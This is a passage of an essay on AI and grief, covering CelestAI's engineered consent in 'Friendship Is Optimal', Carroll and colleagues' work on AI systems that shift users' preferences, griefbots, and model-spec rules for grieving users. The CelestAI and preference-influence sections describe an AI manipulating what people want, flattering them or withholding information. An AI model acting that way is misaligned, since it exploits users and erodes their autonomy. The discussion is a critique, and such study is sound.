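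He calls his alternative to Pearce's world the path of courage. It would remove the kind of pain that "grinds down and destroys a mind" and keep the rest. There would still be broken legs and broken hearts, but "no broken people". He would also make people stronger, so that the remaining pain frightened them less.

Applied to bereavement, this would spare a widow grief that leaves her unable to work or makes her want to die, but not grief she can live through. Psychiatrists draw a similar line when they ask whether grief is disabling, but Yudkowsky's line depends on how much a person can bear. The same loss might destroy one person and not another, and a treatment that strengthened the first would make her pain bearable without reducing it. The line also doesn't address pain that is severe and useless but doesn't destroy anyone. A widow might get through two years of misery intact and still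 wish that someone had shortened it.

### Whether the preference is status quo bias

Yudkowsky is drawn to the path of courage but doesn't settle on it. He admits he hasn't lived both ways and may just be afraid of a world so different from his own. He asks whether there is any reason not to abolish suffering apart from status quo bias "and a handful of worn rationalizations".

The simplest version of the charge fails because he would abolish a great deal of the world's present pain. He thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if the world contained exactly the right amount. If he is biased, it is in where he would stop. He himself wonders whether a child who grew up without slavery or cancer would go on to eliminate broken hearts.

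A commenter on the essay proposed a better test: should a child who grows up in a world without any pain introduce the kind that Yudkowsky would keep? Few people would tell her to. It is hard to see why we should keep broken hearts if they are not worth adding to a world without them.

The test isn't decisive, because her reluctance could also be status quo bias. In De Brigard's experiments, many students who imagined they were already in an experience machine chose to stay there. Someone with no stake in either world would be a fairer judge. Weijers's students were in that position when they chose for Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and half outside it. One could similarly ask people to choose for a stranger who had spent twenty years with heartbreak and twenty without.

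The test is more useful for sorting the reasons for keeping some pain. Yudkowsky worries that deleting large parts of human nature might make the rest collapse into something much simpler. That is a good reason for caution, but it is equally a reason for the child not to add pain to a mind that worked well without it, so it doesn't show that pain is valuable.

The essay also considers George Orwell's suggestion that people can't imagine happiness except as relief or contrast. If contrast were necessary, the child could gain from pain, and the argument would pass the test. But whether it is necessary depends on how minds have to work, and Yudkowsky guesses that engineers could make every roast goose as delightful as the first one is to a starving man.

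The claim that grief is fitting also passes the test, for anyone who accepts it. A woman in Pearce's world whose husband dies would know what she had lost and still rather have him alive, but she would feel less joy, not sorrow. If his death merits sorrow, her response is inadequate even though she has never felt sorrow and doesn't miss it. Someone who doubts, as Crisp does, that deaths merit any particular feeling will find nothing wrong with her response.

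## CelestAI, a fictional machine that satisfies values

The AI that separates Stephen from Helen knows how people would have wanted it to behave, but it acts only on their happiness. In the novella "Friendship Is Optimal" (2012), the pseudonymous writer Iceman imagined a machine that does act on what people value. A programmer called Hanna builds CelestAI to run an online game based on the cartoon *My Little Pony*, and gives it a single goal, to satisfy human values "through friendship and ponies". CelestAI invents a way to upload people, which destroys their bodies and puts their minds into the game permanently, as ponies. Hanna has forbidden it to coerce anyone into this. It needs a person's consent before uploading them, and again before altering their mind so that they enjoy their new life.

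### Unhappiness that CelestAI leaves alone

According to the fan wiki TV Tropes, the people in CelestAI's care have perfect health and feel at most minor pain. They can still suffer mentally, although CelestAI does its best to lessen this, and it leaves some difficulties in place if people value them. New arrivals can immediately walk on four legs, because CelestAI edits the skill into their minds. But David, a lonely man who becomes a unicorn, has to learn magic from the beginning, almost certainly because he valued learning it that way. CelestAI lets people die if they ask to and it is convinced that death would satisfy their values.

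A system like this could leave the widow sad. Suppose she wants to mourn her husband, and would rather face the truth about her loss than be comfortable. CelestAI has to treat her sadness as bad only to the extent that she minds it, whereas a machine that aims at happiness has to treat it as bad whatever she thinks of it. Making her content by having her forget her husband would fail by the values she holds now. CelestAI might help her sleep, or introduce her to another widowed pony, and do nothing about the grief itself.

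That is an advantage over Williamson's robots, which would operate on her, but it lasts only as long as her values don't change.

### How it gets people to say yes

Lars, who has made a fortune from the game, thinks ponies are too girly. At one of the uploading centres he gets drunk on a single virtual beer. According to TV Tropes, the scene suggests that CelestAI put alcohol straight into his blood to make him easier to persuade. Under Hanna's definition, a person consents by saying the right words, even if they are drunk or poorly informed.

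Lars's first month as a pony is miserable. He then learns that CelestAI could have changed his brain to make him enjoy it, and that he would have refused if he had known about this at the start. He asks why CelestAI didn't arrange things so that he would come to want the change, and CelestAI stares at him until he realises that it had done so.

CelestAI waited during that month because an early offer would have failed, though the delay could have looked like respect for Lars's unhappiness. Seneca also waited before consoling Helvia, but he hoped that her distress would ease enough for her to follow an argument, whereas CelestAI needed Lars's distress to continue until he asked for relief.

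Consenting to one change can also bring other changes. Anyone who uploads starts to find ponies physically attractive, because CelestAI adjusts people's minds to suit the new world. A widow who uploaded for companionship could become attracted to stallions before she was ready to be attracted to anyone.

CelestAI can get people to agree to upload without altering their judgement. As more people upload, including those who did essential but unsatisfying jobs, life outside the game deteriorates. Lars complains that his money is becoming worthless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the widow rates life in her town at 10 − 10*f*, where *f* is the share of her neighbours who have left, and always rates uploading at 4. She will refuse to upload until 60% of them have gone, and then accept. She is sober, her wants haven't changed, and nobody has lied to her. CelestAI seldom tells outright lies,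 because people might stop trusting it. Each neighbour may have chosen freely and still have helped to remove her reasons for staying.

The last man on Earth refuses until he dies. CelestAI never forces him, and after his death it turns the planet into computer hardware.

So the ban on coercion protects people who would refuse in any circumstances, but it does little for everyone else, because CelestAI can usually find circumstances in which they will agree. Dworkin's account of interference would cover the worst of this, since nobody told Lars what his first month would be like. It is much less clear that it would cover the emptying of the widow's town.

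### Two sets of wants and one widow

Suppose a system could change what the widow wants, so that she no longer minds much that her husband is dead and is eager to start something new. The invented scores below show how well each option would satisfy the wants she has today and the wants she would have after the change.

| | By her present wants | By her later wants |
|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone | 6 | 6 |
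| Change her wants | 2 | 9 |

Today the widow thinks the change is a disaster, but later she is glad of it. Both scores can be perfectly accurate, so more information about her won't settle which preference to satisfy, and neither will the instruction to satisfy her preferences.

The system could count both her present and her later wants. If her later wants get a weight of *w* and her present ones a weight of 1 − *w*, the score for changing her is 2(1 − *w*) + 9*w*, or 2 + 7*w*, which is more than 6 when *w* is above 4/7. The result therefore depends on *w*, which somebody has to choose. Weighting by time would give her later wants nearly all the weight, because she may live with them for forty years, while her present wants last only until the treatment starts. The system would then justify the treatment mainly by wants that the treatment created.

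*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. Standard methods assume that a person has one fixed reward function, a rule that scores whatever happens. In the paper's model, the person has a cognitive state θ at each step, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each state has its own reward function. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the world. A case is "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best according to every state the person could end up in. The widow's case is ambiguous because leaving her alone is best by one set of wants and changing her is best by the other.

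Since emotions are part of θ, the model covers ordinary treatments for grief as well as exotic rewriting of minds.

### Which wants should count

*R*(θ, *x*) is the score that a person in state θ gives to *x*, what happens at a given step. The widow's state is θ₀ now, θₜ at step *t* and θₕ at the end, and φ is the state she would reach by ideal reflection. The main candidates are as follows.

| Rule | What the system maximises | Verdict in the example |
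|---|---|---|
| Present wants | Σ*R*(θ₀, *x*ₜ) | Leave her alone, 6 against 2 |
| Later wants | Σ*R*(θₕ, *x*ₜ) | Change her, 9 against 6 |
| Wants at each moment | Σ*R*(θₜ, *x*ₜ) | Change her, if there is enough time |
| Wants under ideal reflection | Σ*R*(φ, *x*ₜ) | Depends on two scores that nobody has |
| Only changes she would endorse beforehand | No sum, because she has a veto | Leave her alone unless she agrees |

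Serving the wants people have now stops the system from manufacturing approval, but it can trap them. Suppose that in her first week the widow wants never to laugh again. A year later, like many widows, she finds that she would like to. A system still serving her first-week wants would steer her back to misery. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They describe Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot first learns his preferences. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, even if he would have come to question them. Asking him again every few months may not help, because by then the chatbot will have kept him from changing.

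The rule doesn't even guarantee that a system will leave people's wants alone. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he doesn't expect it to make him happy. If an AI motivates him to become one, he will dislike the life and score every step of it at −10. The AI should still push him into it and keep him there if it goes by his original wants.

An earlier want should sometimes override a later one. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. Like Odysseus, she foresaw the later request and gave instructions about it, whereas the widow who never wants to laugh again hasn't asked anyone to hold her to that.

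**Later wants.** This rule judges each option by what the widow wants in the end. The best argument for it is that people often understand their lives better in retrospect. But the system can choose what she will later want. Suppose a third option gives her a consuming passion for counting clouds, and scores 0 by her present wants and 10 by her later ones. The rule prefers this option to the change that scores 9. It doesn't distinguish a widow who has gained wisdom from one whom the system has made easy to please, and it gives no weight to what she wants now.

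Letting each version of the widow judge her own time seems more even-handed. Suppose the scores are monthly and changing her wants takes a month, during which she scores her treatment at 2. After *n* months, leaving her alone totals 6*n*, and changing her totals 2 + 9(*n* − 1), or 9*n* − 7. Leaving her alone is ahead by 12 to 11 at two months, but changing her is ahead by 20 to 18 at three, and its lead keeps growing.

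Carroll and colleagues find the same pattern with Bob, whom a recommender system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob scores the first step at −100. Once converted, he scores each further step at +100, so a system that plans more than two steps ahead will convert him. They also prove a general result for cases where a person can switch from one reward function to another but can't change back. If the average score after the change is higher than the best average available without it, then over a long enough period the system scores higher by making the change. CelestAI looks after people for hundreds of millions of years, so under this rule almost any permanent gain would outweigh almost any month like Lars's.

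Planning over a shorter period removes that incentive, but a system that optimises only for the next response may offer clickbait, which pleases people at once and leaves them disillusioned afterwards. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid this. A short-sighted companion for the widow might keep her up all night with distractions because she enjoys each one. Training for long-run well-being, as *Position* recommends, would correct this. But according to Carroll and colleagues, planning further ahead also gives a system more ways to influence people and more time to benefit from doing so.

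**Wants under ideal reflection.** In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wish they were, so far as their wishes would then agree. It extends the idea of an informed preference by imagining people with better character as well as better information. Yudkowsky meant it for humanity as a whole, but it can easily be adapted to one person. That version handles Lars well, because what he says while drunk at an uploading centre is poor evidence of what he would want after long reflection.

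Carroll and colleagues put this proposal among those that judge everything by one privileged state of mind, and object that somebody still has to choose that state. The ideal widow could be more detached than the real one, as a Stoic would prefer, or more loyal. Both are recognisable pictures of wisdom, and they would fill in the missing scores differently. It may also be impossible for any actual person to reach the chosen state, in which case nobody could check the answer by experiencing it. In practice the system would extrapolate what the widow would want in that state. If it told her that she would welcome the change if she thought more clearly, she could not refute it, and a system that aimed to get her agreement would have a strong incentive to tell her so.

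**Allowing only changes the widow would endorse beforehand** is the closest of the five rules to Mill, since it leaves the decision to her as she is before the change. It also allows for distinctions that a single score misses. She might accept help with learning to live alone but refuse to stop missing her husband, even if both would raise her later score by the same amount. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no direct way to express a person's preferences about how their own preferences change. They suggest that future versions let people score the transitions between preferences.

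Lars's case is the objection to this rule. He asked for the change to his brain before CelestAI made it, as the rule requires, but CelestAI had arranged the preceding month to make him ask. The natural fix is to count only what he would have endorsed before CelestAI began to influence him. That would have protected Lars, but it creates two problems. Someone who has used such a system since childhood has no earlier views that it didn't influence. And many good changes are ones that nobody would endorse in advance. A new widow may be appalled to hear that she will be cheerful in a year, and if she is one of the people whose grief doesn't fade, a system bound by her first reaction could never help her become cheerful. Mill would accept that result. A hedonist would not, and even a preference theorist may hesitate if the widow is still miserable ten years later.

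### Rules that play safe

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules, including several designed to be cautious. One rule measures the system's actions against the wants a person would have developed if the AI had never existed. This avoids lock-in, because people's wants change without help from machines. It works well for Anna, whose grief fades within months. For Beth, whose distress would last for years, it may mean relying on wants that grief has shaped throughout, and the system would not try to help her form better ones. A stricter rule forbids the system to alter the course of a person's wants. Hardly any conversation with a grieving woman would meet that standard, so the system would do little or nothing.

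They propose that the system act only when every version of the person that could result would rate its policy at least as highly as doing nothing. They call such a policy unambiguously desirable. Changing the widow's wants fails this test, because today's widow scores it at 2 and doing nothing at 6. But suppose that introducing her to a bereavement group, which she is free to leave, scores 7 by both sets of wants. The system may introduce her, even though the group will probably change her a little, because both versions of her would accept it.

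This is an attractive result, and it would let a system help many bereaved people. But inaction is often the only option that passes, as Carroll and colleagues found in Bob's case. The problem seems likely to get worse as systems become more powerful, because everyone the widow could be turned into has a veto, and CelestAI could turn her into almost anyone, including a woman who detests groups. For the rule to be usable, some of those possible women would have to lose their vetoes, and deciding which ones means deciding which kinds of influence are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either make that decision or accept a system that mostly does nothing. They add that if no action is unambiguously good, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

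### What the scores leave out

The widow's scores fit more than one story. In the first, someone puts a drug in her wine. In the second, a friend spends a month persuading her that she doesn't owe her husband lifelong misery, and she is offended at first but grateful later. Each could score 2 by her present wants and 9 by her later ones, yet most people would approve of the friend and condemn the drugging. Carroll and colleagues notice the same thing about Bob. Influence that looked objectionable can look desirable when the mathematics stays the same but the story changes. So no rule that uses only the scores can tell the two apart, even though only the friend gave her reasons that she could examine and reject.

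*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, makes a broader case against treating preferences as basic. One view it disputes is that a system aligned with one person should satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible. It cites difficulties including that preferences change, that some are antisocial, and that it is hard to infer what people want from their behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead hold a system to standards that suit its social role, such as assistant, and that the people affected have agreed on.

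On this view, the question in the widow's case is what someone in that role may do, rather than whose wants take priority. A doctor who made his patients easier to satisfy by changing what they wanted from him would be a bad doctor, even if they later rated him highly. Standards for a role can therefore rule out the drugged wine without adding anything up. They are less help where people disagree about the role itself, as they do about whether Denys's job included making his patient happy. There is also no long-established practice to show what an AI companion owes a widow.

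Some readers like the world that CelestAI makes, and TV Tropes records that some of them needed to be told that the story is cosmic horror and not wish-fulfilment. The disagreement may come partly from judging that world by different wants. The ponies are satisfied by the end, but the people they used to be might have objected to much of what they became.

### What Iceman took back

In a 2023 post, *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction*, Iceman argued that AI had not developed as the story assumed: "Nothing we have actually looks like this story!" CelestAI pursues an explicit goal in ways that its maker would reject, and it improves itself to pursue that goal better. The idea of such a machine came from theorists around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Neither the Go-playing program AlphaGo nor the GPT language models had a utility function of the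 kind those theorists described, and Iceman denied that any existing system was an agent in their sense.

Iceman's remark about agents has dated faster than the one about utility functions, since developers now build systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. But even if Iceman is right on both points, engineered consent remains a risk, because a system doesn't need CelestAI's kind of goal to influence what people want. Carroll and colleagues argue that ordinary training can reward such influence. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to maximising the satisfaction of people's wants at each moment. Language models learn partly from people's comparisons of finished answers. This resembles judging by later wants, because an answer has already affected the person who rates it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may be why some models flatter people or hide information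 from them.

They grant that these comparisons simplify how developers train models, and their examples prove that a problem can occur but don't measure how often it does. Still, the mechanism is much simpler than anything in the novella. If a developer trained a chatbot on the ratings of bereaved users, and users rated it more highly once they had come to depend on it, training would favour replies that made them dependent, even if the chatbot had no plan for them and no idea what they valued.

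## Chatbots that imitate the dead

Some companies sell bereaved people griefbots, which are chatbots that imitate a particular dead person. A widow can send one a message and get a reply in something like her husband's style. Although he is still dead, the griefbot seems to come closer than a pill or an electrode to giving her what she most wants, which is to have him back.

Companies disagree about how long a mourner should use a griefbot. Seance AI intends its griefbot for short-term use, to give a sense of closure, according to Undark (2024). Voinea's *On Grief and Griefbots* notes that You, Only Virtual promises customers they will "Never Have to Say Goodbye".

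### How people make a griefbot

A language model is a program that has learned from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next, so it can continue a conversation. The widow can give it a description of her husband and samples of his emails and texts, and instruct it to reply as him. A developer can also train the model further on his messages so that it picks up his habits. Other software can produce new spoken messages from a recording of his voice. *The Sound of Grief* (Pizzoli, Vergani and colleagues, 2024) discusses this practice. The language model's replies are plausible but may not be what he would have said, and they can describe events that never happened.

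Users do much of the work of making a chatbot resemble the dead person. Li and Lan (2026), in *Remember You*, interviewed 26 people in China, most of whom had turned Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot, into an imitation of someone they had lost. One woman wrote out the history of her relationship with her boyfriend. Another left out anything that might shame her grandmother. When a bot sounded wrong, its user might correct it ("Dad, you never used to talk to me this way") or excuse it, as one man did when he decided that his uncle was old and would naturally forget things.

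### Joshua Barbeau's simulation of his fiancée

*The Simulation of Jessica* (Fagone, 2021), a three-part story in the San Francisco Chronicle, is about one user, Joshua Barbeau, a freelance writer living in a basement apartment near Toronto. His fiancée, Jessica Pereira, had died of a rare liver disease eight years earlier, when she was 23 and he was 26, and he had never moved on. In September 2020 he came across Project December, a website that the programmer Jason Rohrer had built on GPT-3, then one of the most capable language models. Visitors could talk to ready-made characters, including one modelled on Shakespeare, or create their own.

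Barbeau typed in Pereira's full name and gave the site some of her real text messages. He thought her too distinctive for any chatbot to copy, but he was curious and missed her. He talked to the simulation for hours that night. According to Nieman Storyboard, which republished the series with notes, he remained a sceptic but found it easy to believe that some of her real voice was in the replies. He later said that the bot was not her but was "based on her". His own messages also shaped its replies, because a language model continues the whole conversation.

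Rohrer sold conversation time in credits because the model was expensive to run. According to IFLScience's *Project December*, each bot is designed to become increasingly corrupted as its time runs out, until it produces nonsense and stops permanently. One user reported that a bot had begged not to die. A mourner who becomes attached to such a bot can expect a second loss, which may be disturbing to watch.

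### Letting go or keeping a bond

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists thought that healthy mourning ended when the mourner let go of the dead, a view strongly influenced by Freud's work. By this standard, a widow who still talked to her dead husband after several years had failed to finish mourning.

The psychologist Dennis Klass came to doubt this when he studied a self-help group for bereaved parents. They still included their dead children in family life, and they seemed mentally healthy to him. Either the whole group was suffering from pathological grief or the definition of pathology was wrong. In 1996 he, Phyllis Silverman and Steven Nickman published *Continuing Bonds*, a collection of studies arguing that a lasting tie to the dead is a normal part of grief. The tie might consist of memories, imagined conversations, visits to a grave, or traits the mourner has adopted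 from the dead person.

The two theories lead to different expectations about griefbots. If mourning requires letting go, a convincing griefbot should do more harm than a poor one, because it gives the widow more to hold on to, and the heaviest users should recover most slowly. If continuing bonds are normal, her wish to talk to her husband is not a warning sign, and a griefbot might help her the way letters and photographs have helped other people.

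The newer theory doesn't imply that every bond is good for the mourner, and later reviewers concluded that neither keeping nor giving up a bond is generally helpful. One 2006 study linked continuing bonds with worse adjustment among American participants and better adjustment among Chinese ones. Some psychologists also distinguish between taking comfort in memories, which they think is usually healthy, and persistently sensing that the dead person is physically there, which may mean that the loss has not sunk in. A griefbot is hard to place in either category because it draws on memories but exists outside the mourner's mind and answers her.

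A fair test would need a measure that both sides accept. If researchers counted continued attachment as a symptom, the results would support the older theory by definition. They could instead ask whether the widow sleeps, works and enjoys seeing her friends.

### What the studies found

Nobody has yet run that test. Besides Li and Lan's interviews, the most direct evidence comes from two small studies. In *The "Conversation" about Loss*, Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten mourners who used chatbots, about half of whom used them to simulate the person who had died. In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) let 16 people try two griefbots in a single session.

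| Study | Participants | Evidence | Result | Who was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xygkou and colleagues | 10 mourners, 9 of them men | Interviews of about 65 minutes | Overwhelmingly positive | People who tried a chatbot and disliked it; all but one woman |
| Li and Lan | 26 users in China, after 1 to 24 months of use | Interviews of 40 to 60 minutes | Comfort for most, with some blurred memories | People who gave up within a month |
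| Manning and colleagues | 16 adults aged 22 to 50 | Chat logs and interviews | Largely positive, with fears about long-term use | Anyone who had lost a partner or child; repeated users |

None of the three had a comparison group or tracked changes in grief on a standard scale. No one in them simulated a dead spouse or child. The one widower used Replika, a companion chatbot, as a girlfriend rather than as an imitation of his wife. He had been close to suicide and believed the chatbot had saved his life and given him the confidence to go out again.

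Users often described specific kinds of comfort. A woman who had lost her father used her simulation late at night, when she was alone and did not want to burden her friends with the subject again. A granddaughter felt guilty for thinking that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead, and felt that the AI grandmother forgave her, though she knew it wasn't real. A man who had simulated his fiancée told Xygkou and colleagues that he wanted to refresh his memory of her and connect with the memory, not with the bot. He thought griefbots could help alongside therapy, but warned that someone in the middle of grief might use one in a way that made things worse.

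Manning and colleagues compared griefbots that speak as the dead person ("I love tulips") with ones that speak about them ("Jenny's favorite flower was the tulip"). Each participant spent about 20 minutes with each kind, in random order. A researcher passed the messages to GPT-4 with a short description of the dead person and lightly edited the replies, which took a minute or more to arrive. Most participants found the first-person bot more compelling. One said it gave her "the closure I needed so bad", while another found it almost too real. A greeting his stepfather would never have used ruined the conversation for one man, but factual accuracy mattered much less. The paper should be read with some care because it variously describes the relative one woman had lost as her grandmother, her mother and her sister.

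Immediate comfort is weak evidence about the course of grief. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the distress of Anna, the widow in the earlier example who recovers fairly quickly, is 10*e*^(−*t*/6) after *t* months without a griefbot. With one, it starts 30% lower but fades more slowly, as 7*e*^(−*t*/9). She feels better for the first six months or so and worse from then on, and her total distress rises from 60 units to 63. If researchers interviewed her in the third month, she would truthfully say the bot was helping. Half of Li and Lan's interviewees had used theirs for six months or less. The bot could just as easily speed up her recovery, and an interview wouldn't reveal that either.

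Studies of what people expect are even less informative. Participants in *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* expected griefbots to bring comfort after a sudden death. Nursing students in *Possible Health Benefits and Risks of DeepFake Videos* saw some possible benefits but feared that mourners would become dependent and refuse to accept the loss. *Digital grief technology to support bereavement*, a systematic review of 30 articles, reports reductions in grief and depression, but it covers online therapy, support groups and memorials as well as chatbots, so griefbots may not have contributed to those reductions.

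No controlled trial appears to have shown that a griefbot changes grief over time, for better or worse. The large 2026 review of randomised trials did not cover griefbots, judging by the list of treatments in HealthDay's *Psychotherapy can improve grief disorder for bereaved persons* (2026).

### Whether it matters that she knows

Voinea argues that grief has value as a form of learning, drawing on Cholbi and the psychologist Mary-Frances O'Connor. According to O'Connor, the brain learns from a close relationship to expect that the other person will always be around, and the memory of the death contradicts this expectation. That is why a widow may reach for the phone to call her husband. Grieving is partly the slow process of replacing the expectation.

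If this is right, a griefbot could interfere with grief differently from Menand's pill. The pill would relieve the widow's pain, but her husband would still be absent from her daily life. A griefbot would reply when she reached for her phone, which could reinforce her old expectation of reaching him even though she knows he is dead. This hypothesis is reasonable, but none of the studies tested it.

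Voinea also sees a possible benefit. A photograph can remind a woman what her father looked like, but a conversation with the chatbot might revive the part of her that developed through being his daughter. She might remember how good it felt when he protected her, and try to give other people the same feeling. Voinea thinks this could work if the woman keeps some distance and doesn't expect to have him back.

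Many users seem to keep that distance. One told Xygkou and colleagues that he didn't believe he was bringing his friend back but wanted to pretend for a little while. Xygkou and colleagues also mention the philosopher Kathryn Norlock's work on "imaginal relationships" with the dead, which people can value without believing that the dead reply. On this view, a griefbot deceives its user no more than an actor deceives an audience, and Nozick's objection to the experience machine is much weaker here because the user always knows the conversation is simulated.

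The defence covers what users believe about the bot, but not what they come to believe about the past. Li and Lan describe a woman who showed her AI grandmother an old photograph. The bot replied that it had been windy that day, and that the woman had refused to wear her scarf and wrapped it around her grandmother's neck instead. The woman didn't remember this and couldn't tell whether she had forgotten it or the bot had made it up. Another interviewee was gradually forgetting how stern her father had been, because she didn't want him to be like that.

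People idealised the dead long before chatbots, but a chatbot can invent new incidents, which a photograph can't. Suppose a woman confuses these inventions with real memories of her grandmother. An objective-list theorist can count the confusion as a loss of knowledge. A preference theorist will count it as a harm if she wants to remember her grandmother as she was, and a hedonist may see nothing wrong with a pleasant false memory. Imitating the dead may also wrong them. The philosopher Patrick Stokes, whose argument Xygkou and colleagues summarise, worries that mourners could move from remembering the dead to replacing them, and so treat them merely as a means.

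Another worry is that a company controls the bot. Voinea asks whether firms will use griefbots for advertising or manipulation. Even an honest firm can change its product or close. One Replika user, mourning his stepfather, said his companion began to act as if it were angry with him for no reason he could find, and he gave up the friendship. A widow might be hurt much more if an imitation of her husband changed like that. If she pays monthly, the firm also earns more the longer she struggles to stop.

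### Who would be acting paternalistically

A firm is not acting paternalistically if it makes the widow an offer that she understands and can refuse, especially as it also wants her money. Exploiting her would still be wrong, but for a different reason. The firm would come much closer to paternalism if it ended her access after a month because it thought she had grieved enough. Rohrer limited how long his bots lasted to save money, so the limit was not paternalistic, however distressing it was.

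Banning griefbots for mourners' own good would meet all three of Dworkin's conditions for paternalism. It would be hard paternalism if the ban applied to adults who understood what they were buying. A short waiting period after a death would be easier to defend, since new mourners may choose badly and can't foresee how they will feel. Without trials of griefbots, a regulator cannot meet the heavy burden of proof that Dworkin requires. A firm that advertises its bot as a way to heal also lacks evidence from trials. Requiring the firm to prove that claim or drop it would leave mourners free to use the bot.

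We have some reason to distrust the wish to restrict other people's use of griefbots. Participants in Manning and colleagues' study usually worried about someone else becoming dependent. One woman found her own conversation deeply meaningful but feared that her brother would become addicted to looking for answers. She may well have known him better than any regulator could. But if everyone thinks griefbots are safe for themselves and dangerous for others, many people either overestimate themselves or underestimate others.

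### Proposed safeguards

**Clinical supervision.** Manning and colleagues cite Manevich and Aluma, who call for regulation, research and careful clinical use. Shear's patients hold imagined conversations with the dead in which they speak for both sides. With a griefbot, a company's model would supply the dead person's half, so the results of her trials don't necessarily apply. Supervision makes most sense for people who already need treatment. Requiring it for everyone would send many mourners to a clinic they don't need, and would deny a griefbot to people who can't find a therapist they trust.

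**Reminders.** Voinea wants griefbots to remind users constantly that they have no intentions or consciousness. Such reminders would be easy to add but may not change much. When Manning's third-person bot introduced itself as speaking about a grandparent, several participants immediately addressed it as "grandma" or "grandpa". Li and Lan found that errors often made users aware that they were talking to a machine, without any reminder. A user can also know this and still not know whether the scarf was real. Labelling incidents that the model has invented would address that problem more directly, if developers could do it reliably.

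**Time limits and retirement.** Many of Manning's participants feared contact that never ended. A fixed limit would not suit both someone who had finished after two evenings and someone who was just beginning to say what she needed to. The widow could instead consent in advance by choosing a limit at the start and asking the firm to hold her to it, though the firm would need some way to let her reconsider. When the time came, the bot should stop after a goodbye that she had chosen, and she should get a copy of the conversations to keep. It should not decay into nonsense or produce pleas to be kept running. A firm that was closing down could give its users the same notice.

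**The consent of the dead.** HereAfter AI interviews people about their lives, so they know what they are contributing to. Barbeau's fiancée died in 2012, when nobody could have asked her about software like GPT-3. A rule requiring consent would protect the dead person's wishes rather than the user's welfare, so it would not be paternalistic towards the user. It would be hardest on people bereaved suddenly, who often most want to say something they never said. A weaker rule could let relatives make a private bot unless the dead person had objected, but require explicit consent before a company sold access to it or used it in advertising.

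Manning's participants asked who may authorise a griefbot and who may talk to it. Even if a husband had consented in writing to a griefbot of himself, his family might still disagree about it. His widow might find it comforting while his daughter thought it an insult to his memory. The daughter would have little ground for stopping the widow from using it alone, but she could reasonably object if the bot began messaging the daughter too.

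## What developers and laws tell chatbots to do for a grieving user

Instead of using a griefbot, a mourner can talk about her loss to a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. She may already have one on her phone, and it will answer at any hour. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji and colleagues classified about 1.9% of messages as being about relationships or personal reflection. People were sending ChatGPT roughly 2.5 billion messages a day, so that share comes to nearly 50 million. The companies that train these models have to decide in advance whether a model should comfort a grieving user, advise her, refer her to someone else or just listen.

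### One message under two sets of rules

Suppose the widow writes, "My husband died last month. I don't want advice."

OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents describing how their models should respond to people. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) covers the models behind ChatGPT. The version discussed here is from October 2025, and OpenAI has since revised it. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), for example, announced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, from January 2026, covers Claude. Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as the documents describe.

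Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic asks its model to maximise welfare. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue by themselves. Its models are supposed to follow a chain of command in which OpenAI's instructions outrank developers', and developers' outrank users'. Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgement and asks it to weigh a user's long-term flourishing along with what she wants now.

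| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | Help the user feel heard and explore what she is experiencing, not "fix" the problem | Care about her long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest" |
| Autonomy | Make most rules defaults that she can change | Respect her right to decide things within her own life |
| Professional help | Gently encourage further support when appropriate | Don't recommend it automatically whenever someone mentions emotions |
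| Emotional reliance | Never form a relationship that undermines her capacity or desire for human ones | Give support while showing concern that she has other sources of it |

Both sets of rules should produce much the same first reply. The model would say it was sorry and let her talk about her husband if she wanted to, without listing the stages of grief or recommending a therapist. OpenAI's default of encouraging further support applies only "when appropriate", and users can override it, as this one just has. Anthropic objects to automatic referrals because it worries that a model trained to make them, even when they don't help, could learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to.

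OpenAI also warns models not to pretend to know what a user is going through. In one of its examples, a user feels lonely. In the approved reply, the model responds warmly and asks what would help most, while in the rejected one it says it wishes it could hold the user and calls her special. The widow might not know what would help, so even the approved question may be too much for her. An invitation she could ignore would take less effort.

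The rules differ more if the widow writes every night for three months. Anthropic accepts forms of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection", which is close to an informed-preference test. Claude would have to guess whether she would endorse these conversations, and perhaps ask about the sister she used to mention. OpenAI's rule about human relationships is one of the few that no user can switch off. Even if she understands the risks and wants a chatbot to replace her friends, the model must refuse. A refusal made only for her good comes close to hard paternalism, although OpenAI could reply that it is just declining to offer a service.

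Honesty also limits what either model can do to make her feel better. Suppose she asks whether she could have saved her husband by calling an ambulance sooner. Anthropic discusses the similar case of someone whose pet has died of a preventable illness. Claude shouldn't necessarily say that nothing could have been done, but it can point out that hindsight makes things look clearer than they were. A hedonist might prefer a reassuring lie that she would never discover. Anthropic forbids even white lies, partly because Claude talks to so many people that a lie that seems kind in one conversation could damage trust in all the others.

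She may also be writing to a chatbot that another company has built with Claude, perhaps to ask a shop about cancelling her husband's order. Anthropic lets such companies tell Claude not to discuss emotionally difficult topics, but Claude must still tell her that it can't help with her grief there, so that she can look for help elsewhere.

### How people rate comfort from a machine

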